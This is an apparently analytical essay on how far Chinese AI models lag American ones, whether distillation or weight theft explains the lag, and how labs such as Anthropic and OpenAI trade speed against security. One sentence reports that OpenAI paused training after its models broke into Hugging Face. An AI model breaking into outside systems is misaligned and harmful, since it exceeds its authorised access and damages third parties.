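Outsiders can look for the effects of copying by measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones. Some people in Washington think the lag looks like a result of copying.

### Counting the months

The gap is usually measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A statistical method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that were given different tests can be compared on one scale. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last time the best American model scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

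OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 126 points, in March 2023. No Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months and the longest on record. The gap averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and was never shorter than four. It grows daily until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops at once. For example, OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 with 147 points. The best Chinese model had 145 at the end of that year, so the gap had grown to more than eight months.

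This figure measures how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now, whereas lead time is how long Chinese models will need to reach the current American level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. According to Epoch AI, American models have gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If Chinese models were seven points behind and gained ten a year, they would be at the level American models reached six months ago, but would need 8.4 months to reach the current American level.

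### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a method similar to Epoch's but chooses its own tests. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. In July it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which covers Zhipu's best model at the time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out Kimi K3's lag on two indexes.

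Two well-known estimates of the gap are judgements by people close to the subject. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said in June that the lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Amodei wrote at the end of November that the gap was generally six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

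| Who and when | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best public models on the ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with older American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with older American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
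| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Sacks, June 2026 | Personal judgement | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Personal judgement | 6 to 12 months |

Kimi K3 trailed by about five months on the ECI and about six weeks on the Artificial Analysis index. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 was very good at, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI also includes research-level mathematics, where K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

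The choice of tests explains much of the excitement about K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 much weaker than the best American models on cyber tasks. In 41 tasks based on real software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

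Labs can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, so tests that no lab has seen are more informative. DeepSeek V4 was five percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on a public programming test, but 16 points behind on a private one built by CAISI. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about two months behind. But the text of DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put the lag at three to six months.

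CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which protects against the bias of picking tests to fit them. But it is part of the US government, which is competing with China's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that independent indexes show a roughly constant gap while CAISI shows a widening one.

A small percentage gap can also go with a long lag, because scores bunch together when a test is easy. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). CAISI's ratings imply that the odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than for DeepSeek V4. On tasks that V4 solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.8 percent of the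 time, a difference of about three points, while on tasks that V4 solves 30 percent of the time, it would succeed 86 percent of the time, a difference of 56 points.

### What the public gap leaves out

These measurements use public models and release dates, so they leave out the time when an American lab can use a model before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and released Fable 5, a close relative with extra safety training, to the public in June. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would match Mythos in March 2027, nine months after Fable's release, 11 months after the Mythos announcement and more than 12 months after Anthropic's staff had access.

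ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month average for this reason, and cites evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out. Amodei's upper figure may also reflect what he knows about Anthropic's internal models.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good private models and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence, but a thief would keep a stolen model private, so it might not show up in the measured gap.

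### The argument from a steady lag

According to Epoch's figures, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) argues that distillation explains this regularity better than independent invention does. On his account, Chinese labs distil each new American model and release the result a few months later. He thinks the lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation, because China lacks the chips and the concentration of talent to keep up.

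Truly independent labs would indeed have little reason to stay the same distance apart. But a steady gap is what any kind of learning from the leader produces. Take a model like Gan's, in which knowledge from the leader closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Suppose the Chinese labs' own research runs at 30 percent of the American pace, and that what they learn from the Americans closes 10 percent of the gap every month. The gap G stops changing when

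0.3 + 0.1·G = 1

which gives seven months. If a strong American release pushes it to nine, it shrinks again, and if a strong Chinese release cuts it to five, it grows. The 10 percent could come from distillation, from spies or from reading papers, and the gap would be just as steady.

The gap could stay constant even if no lab learned anything from another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively suggests that the gap has changed little because the ratio of US to Chinese computing power has changed little. If both sides' resources multiply at the same rate, the side that started behind stays the same number of months behind.

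Mahmood would do better to argue from the size of the gap. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Washington think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured gap is roughly half that, or 6.5 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so by IFP's estimate each doubling adds 3.25 months, and a 6.5-month lead corresponds to only four times the computing power. Chinese labs therefore perform as if they had a quarter of the Americans' computing power instead of a sixteenth.

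IFP attributes the missing 6.5 months of the American lead to distillation. This fits Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation can let a lab get several times as much out of its computing power. But both estimates rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so they don't confirm each other. The 6.5-month figure also depends on counting chips correctly. If the true American advantage were eightfold, the expected lead would be under ten months, leaving only about three months to explain.

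### Other ways to stay close

Knowing that something can be done helps only those who are behind, as it helped Soviet scientists after Hiroshima. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team had limited public information about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

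**Published research and open weights** probably explain less. Epoch AI points out that knowledge flows in both directions, and because Chinese labs publish more than American ones, openness may help the Americans more. But it also lets Chinese labs learn from each other, which would improve the best Chinese model even if they learned nothing from American labs.

A researcher who returns to China from the United States can bring back years of experience. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both made this move. But overall, the United States gains more talent than China does from the movement of researchers between the two countries. Qian cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025.

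ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Frontier labs pay a high price for new training data and for simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Months later, the sellers often offer the same material more widely at a fraction of the price, so a lab that waits gets much of the benefit through an ordinary purchase, without theft.

These advantages could plausibly add up to several months. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that frontier models' answers give a student model a very good start in reasoning, but thinks that people have oversold the effect and that it is far from the main source of Chinese progress. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. The available figures don't show how much of that total comes from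 lawful sources and how much from unlawful ones.

Cutting off one source of learning would widen the gap, but slowly. If half of what the Chinese labs learn came from distillation and American labs blocked all of it, learning in the example above would close 5 percent of the gap each month, and the gap would grow towards 14 months. It would reach only 8.8 months after half a year and 10.2 after a year.

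New defences against distillation offer a rough test of whether it has kept the gap small. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. It also cited an Epoch comparison that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the old average. If the gap does widen, new limits on renting chips abroad would explain it equally well.

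### The traces that copying would leave

Each way of catching up should change the measurements differently, at least in principle:

| Source of progress | Expected pattern | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A sudden jump in every field, including on private tests, and then a gradual return to the old gap | A breakthrough, or a much larger training run |
| Stolen insights | Better results from the same chips, over several generations of models | Good research by the lab itself |
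| Distillation | Gains a few months after each American release, mainly in skills that the answers display | Tuning to popular tests |
| Honest following | A lag of several months, shorter where the methods are public | A mixture of several sources |

Mahmood repeats a claim that insiders at American labs believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. If Chinese labs had regularly released models built on stolen weights, the US–China gap should sometimes have dropped to a few weeks. On Epoch's measure, it never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025. So either the thefts didn't happen, or the thieves didn't release the models.

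K3 doesn't look like a stolen frontier model, although it looked like a jump on some tests. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* notes that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. A copy of Fable would also have kept Fable's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, unless Moonshot had removed it. Since Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic could compare them with its own.

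K3's pattern of results is more like what people expect from distillation. The White House's April memorandum said that distilled models appear to match the originals on selected tests without reproducing their full performance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. That would make sense if American models refuse many questions on the subject, because a model trained on their answers would then have few to learn from.

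But this pattern is becoming less reliable. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) says the White House's description was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Further training with reinforcement learning can make a distilled model better at some tasks than the model it learned from.

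An uneven profile can also have a cause other than theft. K3 and Fable 5 were the two best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. A lab with too few chips has a strong reason to work on that skill, regardless of whose answers it trained on.

Another possible sign is that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself to users as ChatGPT. Mahmood treats this as evidence that much of V3's training data came from OpenAI. V3 probably did learn this from ChatGPT's answers, but DeepSeek may have collected those answers from the web by accident.

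scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for unnatural acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since roughly August to October 2025. If they were merely repeating American progress a few months late, their top speed should have been the same. The blogger doesn't think much of this as a method, since catching up is easier than leading and the index tests skills that labs can easily train for.

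The theft of insights is the hardest to detect, because a lab would get more from its chips whether it stole a training method or invented it. The measurements are also too imprecise to show the effect. The 90 percent interval for K3's preliminary ECI score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, and American models, improving at 14 points a year, take almost four months to gain that much. Based on the comparison with the Soviet bomb, stolen insights might cut a nine-month lead by two or three months, which is less than the width of that interval.

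American models that stay internal offer a cleaner test for theft, because outsiders can't query them and so can't distil them. Suppose an American lab keeps a model internal for a year and a Chinese lab releases an equally capable one after five months. The Chinese lab could not have distilled the American model, so the remaining explanations would be theft, rapid independent discovery, or help from another lab's public model. Nothing like this has happened with Mythos so far. In December, more than nine months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still predicted that a Chinese equivalent was some months away. A Chinese lab has therefore probably not released a model based on stolen Mythos weights, though this is little evidence against a copy in private use.

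### How a shortage of chips could hide a theft

Theft may have little visible effect if the thief is short of chips. A stolen training method produces no visible result until the thief finishes a training run. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for such a run, and the American labs keep improving their models in the meantime. If the thief has only enough chips to run stolen weights for a small group of users, no public index will include the model.

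By the earlier calculation, six months of stolen insights multiply a lab's effective computing power by 1.7. On IFP's scale, that would narrow the gap by roughly 2.6 months. The gain is less than half of six months because much of the Americans' progress in that time came from having more chips. If the same lab lost half its computing power to new export rules, it would fall back by 3.25 months. Together, the two changes would widen a seven-month gap to about 7.7 months, and an observer would conclude that the restrictions were working and see no sign of the theft.

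Theft could have helped Chinese labs even though the gap has stayed steady in recent years, if something else was widening it over the same period. Epoch AI finds that the difference in computing power used for training has grown somewhat, which by itself should have put the Chinese labs further behind. Something may have offset this, but distillation or better Chinese research would explain it as well as espionage would, so the steady gap is not evidence of theft.

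A sudden improvement in China's chip supply would be more revealing. On IFP's scale, doubling Chinese computing power should shorten the lag by about three months if the American supply stays the same. If the lag shortened by six months, Chinese labs must already have had good methods that they lacked the hardware to use, but it would still be unclear whether they had invented or stolen them.

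## What labs do when security costs time

Labs' own decisions offer some evidence of whether racing makes them neglect security, which test results can't show. Weak security alone proves little, since hackers have also stolen from companies that weren't in an AI race. A case is useful when a lab had to choose between security and speed and explained its choice.

### The memo at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner described his dismissal from OpenAI in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he first showed his 2023 memo on the threat of foreign theft to colleagues and managers, who mostly found it useful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to members of the board. He said he received a formal warning for this, and that someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

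OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking information. He had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers, and he says he had removed the sensitive parts first. He also says the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of his security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

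Aschenbrenner puts the incident after his memo and OpenAI puts it before his arrival, so they may mean different incidents. Outsiders can't settle this without the documents. Even if he is right about everything, executives who punish an employee for going over their heads to the board may have reasons other than competition. His more relevant claim is that colleagues called security their first priority but didn't act that way when it required serious resources or trade-offs. The race models predict this behavior, but the claim comes from one former employee with a grievance.

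OpenAI later tightened its security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects, moved some technology onto computers with no outside connection, and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. It had sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1 in January. In this case competition seems to have improved security, probably because OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its work.

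### Anthropic's narrower promise

Anthropic's conduct is easier to follow because it publishes its safety commitments and dates each revision. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was a voluntary promise to strengthen protections as its models became more capable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

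On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It had previously promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version covered only "basic" insiders, meaning people who have no access to systems that process the model weights and can't request it. It classed anyone who had such access, or could request it even temporarily, as a "sophisticated" insider, and so excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

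Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the May policy did not fully define it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4, though it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

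The timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard to fit the release date, though the company did not say so. One of its employees later gave a different reason. At this level of capability, the employee was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves would contain that threat. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons but much weaker for protecting a lead over China, because a Chinese agency would try to recruit the people whom the new wording left out.

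### The dispute over the cloud companies

The new wording led to a public argument in November 2025, when Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) accused the company of breaking its own policy. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these cloud companies could give such a team physical access to the machines holding the weights, and that machines are hard to protect from an attacker who has physical access.

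Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Another employee argued that the policy had excluded this threat since the May revision and doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

Habryka and the employee then argued about who counts as an insider. Habryka thought Anthropic's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. The employee answered that most people in the group worked at Anthropic, and that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka objected that the policy referred to access to the machines, which many more people have.

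Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three cloud companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless, and he had long considered Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious. His complaint is stronger evidence that the promise was badly written than that a theft is imminent.

Keeping the weights in more data centres also raises the risk of theft by China, which wouldn't need an executive's help if it could recruit a technician at one site. Anthropic could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in fewer places, but it would then have less computing power to serve its customers. It faces this trade-off every time it signs a new cloud contract.

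### The rewrite that cited competitors

When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it named competition as a reason. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen".

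Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against state agencies is in the second group. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that can automate AI research, but does not commit to reaching that level if its competitors don't. It promises only its security research projects and central logs, which could be valuable but don't guarantee any particular level of protection.

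Anthropic wants developers to show that theft of their weights wouldn't help groups backed by "top-tier states" cause a catastrophe, but even the security level it recommends, Level 4, isn't designed to stop those states' top-priority operations.

Anthropic also says it publishes a roadmap of safety goals to put pressure on itself to do work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is direct evidence that managers at a leading lab feel the conflict, although it doesn't show how often they put those priorities ahead of security.

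The argument about competitors is weaker for security than for other precautions, because a lab benefits from guarding its own weights, but it still has some merit. Suppose Anthropic secured a new model perfectly, and a poorly protected American lab built an equally capable one two months later. Anthropic's effort would keep that level of capability from a thief for only two months. The closer the labs are in capability, the less the public gains when only one of them improves its security.

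Other labs had reserved similar freedom earlier. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that some protections benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Three leading labs therefore have safety rules that may depend on their competitors' behaviour. This doesn't prove that competition is the real reason, because a lab that only wanted to save money could use competitors as an excuse.

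### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, though he can speak only for incidents the company knows about.

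According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others. This second group includes senior team leaders and comes mostly from the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable. It is about 2 percent of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but a much larger share of those teams.

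Mathur also describes technical changes at Anthropic. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This gives a thief fewer suppliers to attack as a way into Anthropic's systems, though the new code can have flaws of its own.

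Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as saying that this is typical of what AI now finds across the industry, and adds that other companies have found more. The figure doesn't include flaws that remain, and Amodei doesn't say how many of the 18,000 could have helped someone reach the weights.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and their lead over Chinese labs seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 1.4 months, so its cost depends on which lead one considers:

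| Lead before the delay | Share of the lead used up by six weeks |
|---|---|
| 1 month over an American competitor | All of it, and the competitor moves ahead |
| 2 months over an American competitor | 69% |
| 3 months over an American competitor | 46% |
| 6 months over Chinese labs | 23% |
| 12 months over Chinese labs | 12% |

These shares are upper limits. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, but far from all. If it recovered a third of the six weeks, the real delay would be four weeks. Against China, even the full six weeks is well within the delay that would be worthwhile for a nine-month lead, based on the earlier calculation.

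Delaying training also protects a model from theft in a way that delaying its release does not, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, which Amodei has said probably lost it much of a lead of several months. The finished weights were on its servers the whole time. Six weeks of security work before training may therefore do more to prevent theft than waiting four months to release a finished model.

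### How much the delay proves

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and won't see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October. The company told investors that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned that such pauses could leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches is sceptical of the company's motives but believes that some delay did occur, because a false statement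 in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that the market rewards security. But a lab can't cite this case as evidence that shareholders will punish it.

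The delay shows that a leading lab can give up time for security while it is racing, though the race may already have caused some neglect. Amodei wrote that the company's security at the time fell short of what its next generation of models required.

Anthropic was also unusually well placed to accept the delay. It had the highest-ranked model when Amodei published the essay. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A lab in third place with less money would give up more by waiting. thezvi also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, thinks Amodei's essay implies that the company won't stand by while competitors pass it.

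OpenAI paused some training earlier in the year after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, NDTV reports. In September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both decisions delayed work, but OpenAI made them because of what the models might do, not because someone might steal them. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is publicly known to have postponed a training run to guard against theft. The three companies share information about distillation through an industry body, as AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* describes, but that takes them very little time.

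Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic was able to wait because new defences against distillation had set the Chinese labs back. If so, competition with China still affects how much time a lab spends on security, and Anthropic spent more when the pressure eased. But its models had also become more tempting to steal, which would explain the extra time equally well, and one delay at one company isn't enough evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

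### How China guards its own researchers

China has also accepted trade-offs to protect its AI secrets, although the known measures mostly concern people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel abroad freely because DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports.

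These measures suit labs that publish their weights but keep valuable knowledge in their employees' heads. They do nothing against hackers, and researchers who can't travel can still send messages out of the country. The measures mostly hurt the researchers, who lose contact with colleagues abroad and can't easily take another job. Chinese labs may later find it harder to recruit people working in America if those people decide that returning home would mean giving up their passports.

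An American lab couldn't confiscate its employees' passports, and many employees would leave if it tried. China can therefore impose some precautions faster than the United States can. Both governments seem worried about losing know-how, so Chinese labs probably have something worth taking too.

### Who should pay for protection

When a lab delays voluntarily, it alone loses the time. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants a law that requires frontier developers to assess security risks before training a model or using it internally, and that lets regulators block models whose capabilities grow without matching improvements in safety and security.

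A mandatory standard would keep American labs from losing ground to each other, but it wouldn't bind Chinese labs. If every American lab had to wait six weeks, the national lead would shrink by up to 12 to 23 percent on Amodei's figures, but the chance of losing most of it at once would fall. The delay is worthwhile only if the measures work, and a fixed list of requirements might soon be out of date.

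Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford the security costs, while a lab still trying to reach the frontier would have to pay the same amount with far less money. Legislators could reduce this problem by tying the required protection to what a model can do. A small lab would then be required to have strong security only when it had something a foreign agency would want to steal, and at that point a lack of money would not be a good reason to exempt it.

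The details of such a law matter more than general support for one. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Poor protection of a model's weights might never meet that threshold, since nobody could prove that a theft was imminent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of protection.

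The government could instead help the labs defend themselves, at the taxpayer's expense. Agencies have some things that labs can't buy, including secret knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate and the power to run full background checks. But it is hard to see why the public should pay for security that a company with $131 billion could buy on its own. An agency that protects a lab would also learn a great deal about it, which some employees and foreign customers would dislike.

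Another option is to make security a condition of public support. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, and companies that wanted a site had to propose measures against theft and intrusion. President Trump revoked the order that July. Conditions like these are easier to defend than a general mandate, because the government can reasonably ask for something in return for public land or power. But a rich lab can avoid them by building on private land.

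A common security standard, with government help for the hardest parts, would best address the incentive problem. Each lab would have to pay for ordinary protection, and none would gain by skipping it. The weakness is that Congress could easily take longer to pass a law than a lab takes to train its next model.

### What secrecy costs

Tighter security slows research, because people can't build on results they aren't allowed to see. One person told the Financial Times that early in OpenAI's clampdown, employees had either full access or none. The company later gave people access to the particular projects they needed. Anthropic's restricted clusters may slow research less than company-wide rules would, since they apply first to its most sensitive models. Neither company has published an estimate of how much research time it loses to these precautions, so it is untested whether strict security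 would ruin a lab or barely slow it down.

Secrecy also makes a lab harder to check. Clinton couldn't explain how Anthropic protected its weights at the cloud companies, and Habryka accepted that publishing such details might help attackers. When METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research in 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Tech Trenches. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have given outside evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

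Toner's distinction between test results and trade secrets solves part of this problem, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check the security itself. That requires evaluators who can see the lab's secrets without leaking them. If 20 evaluators had full access and leaked at the rate Dean assumed for employees, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them leaked. A small, vetted team would lower that risk, but the public would then have to trust what a few people reported.

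Tighter security could do the most harm to researchers born in China. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, which it ended after critics accused it of treating people of Chinese origin as suspects. As the programme was ending, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. The results were published in 2023. 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

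Excluding researchers from China matters for the race as well as for fairness. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. In a lab of 1,000 people with the same share, there would be five leakers at Dean's rate. Even if all five were among the 380 with first degrees from China, excluding the whole group would also remove 375 honest researchers. Some of them would probably take their experience to Chinese labs, which would be legal.

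If Aschenbrenner reports them correctly, his critics in the personnel department drew the wrong conclusion from a real danger. A lab can take Chinese espionage seriously without judging employees by where they were born. It can limit and log everyone's access to the most valuable files, and investigate what people do with them. These controls would also catch an employee who was in debt or angry with the company, whom a rule about nationality would miss.
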